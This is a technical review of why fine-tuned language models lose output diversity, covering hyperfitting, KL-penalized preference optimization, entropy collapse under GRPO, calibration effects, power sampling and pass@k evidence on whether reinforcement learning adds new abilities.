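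Carlsson and colleagues measured two chat models before and after hyperfitting. In DeepSeek 7B Chat, TTR rose from 56.2% to 63.3% and the mean probability of the top token rose from 53.0% to 75.0%. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, TTR rose from 55.7% to 62.0% and the mean probability of the top token rose from 50.1% to 74.0%. The gains in TTR were much smaller than in the base models because the chat models already repeated themselves less. Both chat models continued plain text without any instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how hyperfitting affects their answers to users.

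### Similarity to human writing

TTR and bigram repetition can't distinguish varied prose from varied nonsense, so Li and colleagues also used MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed MAUVE to detect two kinds of error. A model may write text that people would hardly ever write, such as a loop, or fail to produce some of what people do write.

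If P is the distribution of human text and Q is the model's, KL(Q‖P) measures the first error and KL(P‖Q) the second. Either can be infinite, for example when a model gives zero probability to something a person wrote. Pillutla and colleagues therefore compare both distributions with a mixture:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

MAUVE is the area under the curve formed by plotting exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)) against exp(−c·KL(P‖R)) for every λ between 0 and 1, where c is a scaling constant. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap. In practice, a language model turns each text into a vector, an algorithm groups similar vectors into clusters, and the calculation uses the share of human texts and the share of generated texts that fall in each cluster.

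Li and colleagues found that greedy text from the original Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 scored between 0.01 and 0.08. They tested three hyperfitted models on two collections of stories and one of news, and eight of the nine scores were between 0.82 and 0.97. The other was 0.27, for Llama 3.2 on one of the story collections. Its TTR there was 0.65, about the same as in the other tests, so TTR did not reveal the problem. Li and colleagues do not explain the low score, and they leave it out of their main comparison with other decoding methods.

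The scores may also be unreliable. The documentation for the *MAUVE* software recommends at least a few thousand texts on each side of the comparison, and Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000. Li and colleagues don't state how many they used, but they measured TTR and repetition on only 20 or 30 texts per model. Even an accurate score would not rule out mode collapse, because these tests compare texts written from many different openings.

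### Why the new ranking might work better

Li and colleagues trained for 260 epochs, compared with 20 for Carlsson and colleagues. The longer training probably added little reordering, since about 38% of TinyLlama's top choices had already changed by epoch 60. It is less clear whether the last-layer expansion also appears after 20 epochs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model above 8 billion parameters and that their main measures don't cover coherence or factual accuracy.

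Their results also don't explain why training on a small set of texts should improve the ranking. Hyperfitting changed about two fifths of TinyLlama's top tokens, but the model's error rate on human text stayed fairly stable, so the new choices were apparently no better at predicting what people write next. They may still be better continuations, as the top-rank encouragement hypothesis of Carlsson and colleagues predicts. Testing that would require people to compare the original and hyperfitted models' top choices at the same points in a text, without knowing which model made them.

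## Why do preference tuning and reinforcement learning narrow a model's outputs?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to match the frequencies in its data. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning maximize a reward instead, and a small difference in reward can move almost all the probability to one response.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that if training only maximizes the average reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, putting all the probability on one of them is as good as spreading it among them, so the objective does not reward variety.

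Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before this stage. If π(y) is the trained model's probability for a whole response y, and r(y) is the reward, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

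where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r(y) gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimum.

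*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this formula as proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response that the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak because, with β at 0.1, a reward difference of 1 point reduces the lower-reward response's probability relative to the other's by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

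At the optimum, responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, and the choice narrows only where rewards differ. Explaining mode collapse therefore requires showing why equally good responses would receive different rewards, or why small differences in reward have such large effects.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters prefer familiar text. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. Their model of the reward adds a bonus for text that the reference model finds probable:

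r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

Among responses of equal quality, the optimal distribution is the reference distribution raised to a power above 1 and rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.64 nats.

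This only sharpens the distribution over whole responses, which differs from lowering the temperature of each token. For example, suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and then picks one of ten equally likely endings, and otherwise starts with "B" and always ends the same way. Each response starting with "A" has a probability of 0.06, compared with 0.4 for the one starting with "B". Cubing these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers the total for "A" from 60% to 3%. "B" becomes the more likely first token, which no change of token temperature could achieve.

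Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters still found the more probable response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

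Raters clearly favored probable text, but some of that preference may reflect better writing or more complete answers. Of two responses matched on correctness, one can still be clumsy, incomplete or badly organized, and a base model would probably give clumsy text a lower probability.

We also can't use the estimate to work out how strong the sharpening is, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α with log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. With β at 0.1, a weight of 0.57 on the whole log-probability would mean a power of 6.7. If the weight applies to the average over tokens, the power for a 100-token response would be only about 1.06. The ratings may also be on a different scale from the reward used in training.

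### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues also devised a prompting method, Verbalized Sampling, that gets more variety from a tuned model without retraining it. The user asks for several responses at once with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. When asked for one joke, it gives a stock joke, but when asked for a distribution of jokes, its most typical response may resemble the distribution it learned in pretraining.

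They tested this by asking models to name a US state. Asked directly, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave states with probabilities, those probabilities, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a large pretraining dataset. In creative writing, the method scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as direct prompting on a measure of variety in meaning, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

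Verbalized Sampling may not need the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with simply asking for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, Verbalized Sampling had coverage scores of 87.2% with GPT-4o and 93.8% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while the simpler prompt had scores of 92.8% and 92.4%. Verbalized Sampling did better when the instructions were in the system prompt, by 1.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.3 for Llama. Success with either prompt shows that a tuned model can still produce varied answers, but it doesn't show that typicality bias caused the loss of variety, since asking for a list could help whatever the cause.

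### How small preferences become near-certainties

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, explain mode collapse without assuming any bias toward familiar text. Reward models usually assume that the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If a share p of raters prefers it, the difference is ln[p / (1 − p)], and the optimum gives

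odds of the first response = reference odds × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows the optimal probability of the first response when the reference model gives both responses equal probability.

| Raters who prefer the first response | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
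|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which they split into two parts:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

The first part rewards entropy, and the second rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. Since β multiplies both, a developer who lowers it to let the model move away from the reference also lowers the reward for entropy. With a separate weight of 1 on the entropy, an 80/20 preference in this example would produce a model that gives the two responses 80% and 20% of the time.

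*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to reward maximization and describes the penalty for departing from the reference model as only counteracting it. This account better explains the direction of the effect, because strengthening the penalty brings the optimum closer to the reference model, and removing the penalty allows complete collapse. Slocum and colleagues are right, though, that the usual penalty is a poor way to protect variety, because it can't do so without also keeping the model close to the reference.

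Their explanation is compatible with typicality bias. A mild preference for familiar text creates small differences in reward between equally good responses, and a small β turns them into large differences in probability. The power 1 + α/β depends on both the strength of that preference, α, and on β.

The same calculation suggests why preference tuning makes models overconfident. If raters pick the correct answer to a certain kind of question 80% of the time, the optimal model can give that answer a probability of 99.9999%. Training runs stop before reaching the optimum, so these figures show the direction in which training pushes a model rather than where a released model ends up. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the DPO version of Mistral-7B was far worse calibrated than its SFT version, which is consistent with this effect.

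### How much tuned models narrow

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the whole response in nats and N is its length in tokens. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and a model with no uncertainty would have a factor of 1. They sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks ranging from multiple-choice reasoning to news and stories.

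Tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than base models, and sometimes ten times lower at the start of a response (for example, 1.2 instead of 12). Tuning also means that changing the decoding settings has little effect, since a nucleus of 0.9 often contains only one token.

The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of supervised fine-tuning. The tuned models also received their prompts in a chat template, and the opening of a response strongly affects the branching factor. When Yang and colleagues gave base models a short opening in the style of a tuned model, such as "Sure", the branching factor dropped quickly. They suggest that post-training mainly steers models onto predictable paths that already exist in the base model.

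A low branching factor still allows many different texts. At a branching factor of 1.2, a 100-token response has as much entropy as a choice among about 80 million equally likely texts. But most of that variety could be in wording, and a reader may not care whether a story says "large" or "big" if the plot is the same.

Random choices are easier to compare because the valid answers are known in advance. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models 15 tasks such as picking a digit or rolling a die. For each task they used 100 different openings and collected 2,000 valid answers to each. They followed two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, through every stage of post-training.

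The base models' favorite numbers depended heavily on the opening. After SFT, all 100 openings led to nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled the base model's distribution for one of them. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto that distribution's main options. The researchers chose that base distribution because it was the closest of the 100, so some resemblance was inevitable. But the differences between openings disappeared during SFT, before any preference tuning, and that result doesn't depend on which base distribution they chose.

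### The same names in different models' stories

When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 10,000 random personas at a temperature of 1, more than 10% were named Astrid. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examines whether names repeat in this way across 44,782 stories in four languages, written by 20 configurations of ten underlying models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3.6, GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

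When the prompt gave no instructions about names, a model's most common name belonged to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. In about nine in ten models, that name was one of a small set already known to recur in AI fiction. Two characters drawn at random from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time, about as often as if each name were drawn at random from 14 equally likely ones.

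The same names were often the most frequent across different models. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most common in all four languages. Real-life popularity does not fully explain this, since Leo accounted for 16.6% of the characters in French stories but only 0.7% of births in the French register. Some names were common in only one model's stories, such as Tiber in Gemma's.

When the researchers gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it to avoid them, those names nearly vanished, but new favorites mostly took their place. Gemma used Hemlock 44 times, and the share of names in English stories that appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, began to name them and chose Zorvath 78 times. Having the models reason before writing didn't help either.

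A version of Verbalized Sampling worked much better. The model first wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program drew one set. This reduced the chance of a shared name by 89% on average. Filling in the placeholders without proposing five sets did not reduce the concentration.

The study doesn't compare base models with their tuned versions, so it can't show which stage of training creates these habits. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's frequent stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Neither typicality bias nor a small β would explain that model's habit, which came from the content of its post-training examples.

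### SFT can correct the variety in either direction

If narrow examples can reduce variety, representative examples should be able to restore it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They divided the model's collision probability by that of human answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as human answers, a higher ratio means they vary too little, and a lower one means they vary too much.

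They trained four instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma family and two from Qwen3.5, on individual people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose an answer. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, the ratios for all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of 1.

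On programming problems, the researchers measured variety by comparing the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches. The Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, and the Qwen models were more varied. SFT on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level, increasing variety in the Gemma models and reducing it in the Qwen models.

Small datasets could narrow a model's outputs further. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started near the right level but rose as high as 2.22 early in training on one survey before recovering. Random error in a small sample helps explain this. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and half of all training runs learn 70/30 while the other half learn 30/70. The runs average to the correct 50/50 split, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50. Other errors can make a model's outputs too varied, so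 a small sample can narrow or widen them overall.

With enough data the discrepancy has to shrink, because Skobelev and colleagues proved that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

where C is the collision probability, p is the human distribution and q is the model's. SFT on human answers lowers the KL divergence, and zero divergence leaves no room for a difference in variety. In the earlier example of Models A and B, the two collision probabilities are 0.58 and 0.98, a difference of 0.40, and the bound is 0.88.

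This theorem gives no such guarantee for preference tuning. When β is small, the optimum of the reward is a narrow distribution rather than the human one, so more preference data would only bring the model closer to that narrow target. The theorem is also consistent with the collapse that Samanta and colleagues saw after SFT, because general instruction data contains few examples of people choosing random numbers. The training data has to represent the variety a developer wants, and such data is much easier to collect for survey answers than for novels.

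### Why entropy falls during RLVR

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), no rater has to like familiar text for entropy to fall. The common method GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four attempts is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the other three get 0, the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an attempt is assigned that attempt's advantage. Training then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

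Consider an idealized update that adds η times its average advantage to each token's logit. The new probability is proportional to p(i) exp(ηA(i)), the same form as the KL-regularized optimum. For a small η, the change in entropy is

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, A)

where the covariance is positive if the more probable tokens tend to have higher advantages. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew attention to this relationship in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Take two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an η of 0.5. If the likely token has an advantage 1 point higher, its probability rises to 0.87 and entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.39 nats. If the unlikely token has the higher advantage, entropy rises to 0.60. A model that already solves many of its training problems will find that its likely choices succeed more often than its unlikely ones, so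 the first case tends to dominate.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, worked out the effect of individual tokens.

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct response | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong response | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In their approximation, a token counts as likely if its probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that position. The distribution over the next token after "So long and thanks for" has an entropy of 1.21 nats, so the boundary is 0.30. Rewarding "all", which has a probability of 0.44, lowers the entropy, and rewarding "that", which has a probability of 0.08, raises it.

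Hao and colleagues also found that Cui and colleagues' covariance estimate predicts entropy changes poorly. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its correlation with the actual change was 0.03, compared with 0.42 for Hao and colleagues' own formula. They attribute the error to an assumption that entropy is the same for every problem in a batch. The covariance still explains why entropy tends to fall, but it isn't accurate enough to identify which updates are responsible.

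Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, attribute the loss of entropy to training on tokens in correct responses that already have a probability above 0.99. The probability of each token can rise very little, but a long response contains many such tokens. When Du and colleagues excluded these tokens when training three Qwen3 models, entropy rose instead of falling. Excluding them only when entropy was below a target kept entropy near that target.

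### Clipping, repeated updates and data

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems to study what else affects entropy.

Clipping is one influence on how much GRPO narrows a model's outputs. The algorithm often makes several updates with the same batch of attempts. To keep these updates small, it stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value at the start of the batch, and stops lowering it once it falls to 0.8 times that value. A token that starts at 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012 before training stops promoting it. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches the upper limit, which would be 1.08. The upper limit mainly restrains unlikely tokens in correct responses, and making those tokens more likely would raise entropy.

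Jin and colleagues found that raising the upper limit to 1.28 prevented the collapse and even increased entropy during training. Lowering the lower limit to 0.72 had the opposite effect, since it let training further reduce the probability of unlikely tokens in wrong responses.

Under the usual limits, entropy fell more steeply with more updates per batch. The reported entropy was 0.118 with one update, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Less varied training problems also tended to produce lower entropy, but a model trained on about 600 problems was roughly as accurate as one trained on all 17,000.

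The sign of the advantage affected entropy most. The model that Jin and colleagues trained without any negative-advantage tokens ended with the lowest entropy of all their models, and the one they trained without any positive-advantage tokens ended with the highest. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast.

### Does higher accuracy require lower entropy?

Cui and colleagues argued that RLVR improves performance by using up entropy. If so, accuracy should stop improving once the entropy is gone, and keeping entropy high should reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues tested this with an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the model's entropy to the objective. A fixed weight for the bonus is hard to choose, because one that is too small has no effect and one that is too large makes entropy rise sharply. They therefore applied the bonus only when entropy was below 0.37, its value before training,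 and increased the weight for as long as entropy stayed below that level.

Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold, while accuracy kept rising. The table compares this run with several others. Each accuracy is the average over 64 attempts per problem.

| Training | Entropy | Five mathematics tests | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 20.4% | 3.6% | 22.7% |
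| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% | 29.8% |
| With the adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| With the upper limit at 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 5.9% | 31.4% |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 10.9% | 28.2% |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 3.6% | 33.7% |

In mathematics, the run with the entropy bonus more than doubled the original model's accuracy and beat ordinary GRPO by 0.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that accuracy can improve without a loss of entropy. It is weaker evidence that preserving entropy improves accuracy, because the gain over GRPO is so small.

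In coding, however, the four models with the lowest entropy had the four highest scores among the 19 trained models that Jin and colleagues compared, even though all the training problems were mathematical. This is possibly because a single badly chosen token can break a program, and a lower-entropy model makes fewer such errors. Models with higher entropy tended to follow instructions better. Entropy alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do on an unfamiliar task, and single-answer accuracy doesn't measure what a model can solve in many attempts.

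Jin and colleagues also controlled entropy by changing the weight of tokens with positive advantages. Their best version raised this weight when entropy was above 0.2 and lowered it when entropy was below that. The resulting model had an entropy of 0.187 and averaged 45.7% in mathematics, the highest of any method they tried, though again by a small margin.

### Are the trained models overconfident?

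Jin and colleagues examined confidence by comparing the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave right responses higher probabilities. After GRPO, both kinds were more probable and the gap between them was narrower. A negative entropy bonus, which encourages entropy collapse, made both changes larger, and a positive bonus made them smaller.

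They describe this as worse calibration, but a gap between right and wrong responses measures discrimination. Average token probability is also a crude measure of confidence in the final answer, since a model could give every response a higher token probability just because it had converged on one way of writing out solutions.

Even the loss of discrimination is uncertain. If training halved every response's average log-probability, the gap between right and wrong responses would halve, but the ranking of responses and the AUROC would stay the same. Some narrowing of the gap is also almost unavoidable at very low entropy, because the average negative log-probability of a model's own samples equals its entropy. At an entropy of 0.018, right and wrong responses must both have averages close to zero unless wrong ones are rare. Comparing the AUROC before and after training would show whether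 the model had become worse at separating right responses from wrong ones.

A more direct reason to expect overconfidence is that rewarding correct answers favors always giving the most likely answer, as in the earlier 60/40 example. Doing so raises semantic confidence to 100%.

GRPO can also cause overconfidence when the reward scores a stated probability. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied predictions of uncertain outcomes and traced the overconfidence to dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9, each with a reward of minus its squared error. If the event happens, 0.9 scores 0.08 higher. If it doesn't, 0.7 scores 0.32 higher. On average, 0.7 scores 0.04 higher, as it should under a proper scoring rule.

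Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of these margins. In a group of two, the better prediction always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. The prediction of 0.9 scores better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training favors it over the correct probability of 0.7. Without the division, training would favor 0.7.

This mechanism doesn't explain overconfidence on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Each problem's correct answer is fixed, so rescaling the advantages can't make training favor a wrong one.

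## Do sharpened models solve problems the base model could not?

Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Some training methods also increase the number of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. It is much harder to show that the base model could never have solved those problems, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some probability.

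### Counting solved problems

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 0.05 and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.96. Suppose training then makes it always right on half of the problems and always wrong on the other half, so pass@1 and pass@64 are both 0.5. The trained model is ten times as accurate on a single attempt, but with 14 or more attempts per problem, the base model solves more of them.

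The debate began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which applied this test to models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both were given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained all the trained models' reasoning paths, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

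Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports the same crossover for Qwen3-14B after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, but with only 30 mathematics problems. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a change from 20 solved problems to 19. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the loss could easily be chance. The trained model also solved none of the ten problems that the original model never solved, which is slightly better evidence against new abilities. Verma canceled a longer training run because of this result, but acknowledges that a longer recipe with more varied tasks might give a different one.

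### Sharpening without a reward

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, it should be possible to get the same benefit by sharpening the base model directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which draws whole responses from the distribution

π(y) = p(y)^α / Z

where p(y) is the base model's probability for the response y, α is a number above 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is pure sharpening of whole responses. It differs from sampling each token at a temperature of 1/α, a point that *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) also stresses. Under the power distribution, the probability of a next token x is proportional to

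p(x)^α × Σ p(f | x)^α

where the sum covers every possible continuation f. A low temperature includes only the first factor. The sum is large when a token leads to a few very probable continuations and small when it leads to many improbable ones. In the earlier example, "A" led to ten equally likely endings and "B" to only one, so cubing the probabilities of whole responses made "B" the likelier first token. A temperature of 1/3 would instead raise the probability of "A" from 60% to 77%.

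No program can calculate Z, which is a sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du used an approximate procedure called Metropolis–Hastings sampling. The program writes the response in blocks. After each block it repeatedly picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. If the base model proposes the rewrites at a temperature of 1, the probability of keeping one is

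min(1, [p(new) / p(old)]^(α − 1))

With α at 4, the program always keeps a more probable version and keeps one that is half as probable an eighth of the time. At the usual settings of 16 blocks with ten rewrites each, it generates about 40 times as many tokens as the response contains, by the formula in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026). *Power-SMC* (Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster with about the same accuracy.

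Karan and Du report that power sampling matched, and sometimes beat, a leading reinforcement learning method on single attempts, without any training or answer checking. Meng and colleagues modified power sampling to also prefer responses whose tokens stay uncertain until late in the network's layers. Compared with models trained on mathematics using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, their sampler was slightly less accurate on mathematics but more accurate on GPQA science questions with all three models they tested.

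Results on harder problems are less impressive. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares power sampling with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, using Qwen3-4B-Base and eight responses per problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, 33 of the 240 responses from power sampling were correct (13.75%), compared with 23 from ordinary sampling (9.58%). Greedy decoding scored 13.33%, about the same as power sampling. On 90 older AIME problems, both sampling methods scored 10.00% and greedy decoding 11.11%. Across all 120 problems, power sampling nearly doubled the share of responses that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. A repetitive response contains many tokens with probabilities close to 1, so sharpening the distribution over whole responses can favor it.

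Power sampling and reinforcement learning seem to change similar parts of a response. According to *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the power distribution differs from the base distribution mainly at a few high-entropy tokens, where the model could continue in several ways. Verma measured how much reinforcement learning changed the log-probabilities of 2,048 tokens, and found that the 5% with the highest entropy accounted for half of the total change. Some of this concentration is inevitable, because a token with a probability near 1 can hardly become more probable.

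### Pure sharpening against task rewards

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with task rewards in the same reinforcement learning system. Some runs gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, while others used the log-probability of the response under the original model as the reward, so that training aimed at the original model's most probable response. The table shows accuracy on single attempts. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and HMMT is a high-school math competition. "Best" is a checkpoint from before the run deteriorated.

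| Model and test | Original | Power sampling, α = 4 | Trained to sharpen, best | Trained to sharpen, last | Task reward, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 38.2% | 46.3% | 40.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH-500 | 58.3% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 19.6% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5% | 27.6% | 35.4% | 12.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6% | 24.4% | 28.5% | 19.9% | 32.2% |
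| Qwen3 4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4% | 6.9% | 13.6% | 4.9% | 16.6% |

Training the models to sharpen their outputs helped at first but then ruined all three. Mittal and colleagues argue that the training objective caused this because it favors short, careless answers over long, careful ones, just as the most probable output in machine translation was often an empty string.

Two observations support this explanation. The sharpening reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, so the optimization itself was working. When the researchers ignored the end-of-text marker during training, so that every response had the same length, accuracy no longer collapsed. Final accuracy on MATH-500 was then 44.5% for Llama and 60.0% for Qwen2.5, slightly better than the original models but below the 50.6% and 65.8% that training with task rewards achieved under the same conditions.

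On this account, power sampling works on easier problems partly because it is too weak to reach its optimum. However, the accuracy figures for power sampling may be too low. With α at 1, the method should reproduce ordinary sampling, but it was 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate than the original model on the three competitions. Something in the implementation or its settings apparently reduced accuracy even without sharpening.

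The experiment is good evidence that task rewards do more than pure sharpening. A task reward can move a correct response ahead of a more probable wrong one, which pure sharpening can never do. But this doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because a task reward could still be selecting correct solutions that the original model produced only rarely.

Pass@16 can rise even if training teaches the model no new solutions. Qwen3 4B was sharpened with a reward that contained no information about which answers were correct. At the best checkpoint, pass@16 had risen from 45.6% to 60.0% on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025 and from 21.1% to 30.0% on HMMT. Sharpening also shortened the responses, which may have helped more of them reach an answer before a length limit.

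### Gains at every k that researchers tested

*KARL* (2026), a report by Databricks, presents evidence that reinforcement learning can expand a model's abilities. The company trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to search collections of documents and answer questions about them. One version learned to write biomedical reports. These earn partial credit for each required fact, so Databricks measured max@k, the average best score in k attempts. After three rounds of training, one attempt by the trained model scored as high as the best of eight by the original, and the best of two scored higher than the original's best of 16.

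That is a large practical improvement, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out a later crossover. Verma's trained model was also ahead at k = 16 but had fallen behind by k = 64.

*KARL* also tracks individual questions from a task that requires finding one person or thing that meets several conditions. The original model and a version trained on this task each made 16 attempts per question. Of the questions that the original model never answered correctly, the trained model answered 37.2% correctly at least once. Databricks had removed these questions from the training data, so the model had not memorized their answers.

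Some of those questions would probably have changed category without any training. A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 attempts. Running the original model a second time would have shown how much of the 37.2% was due to chance. Part of the real improvement may have come from more efficient searching. The original model often reached the 200-step limit on this task, and in a related run, the median search fell from 50 steps to 20 after one round of training.

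Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest that the outcome depends on the training that precedes reinforcement learning. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to intermediate checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same questions greatly increased pass@32, and reinforcement learning after SFT slightly reduced it.

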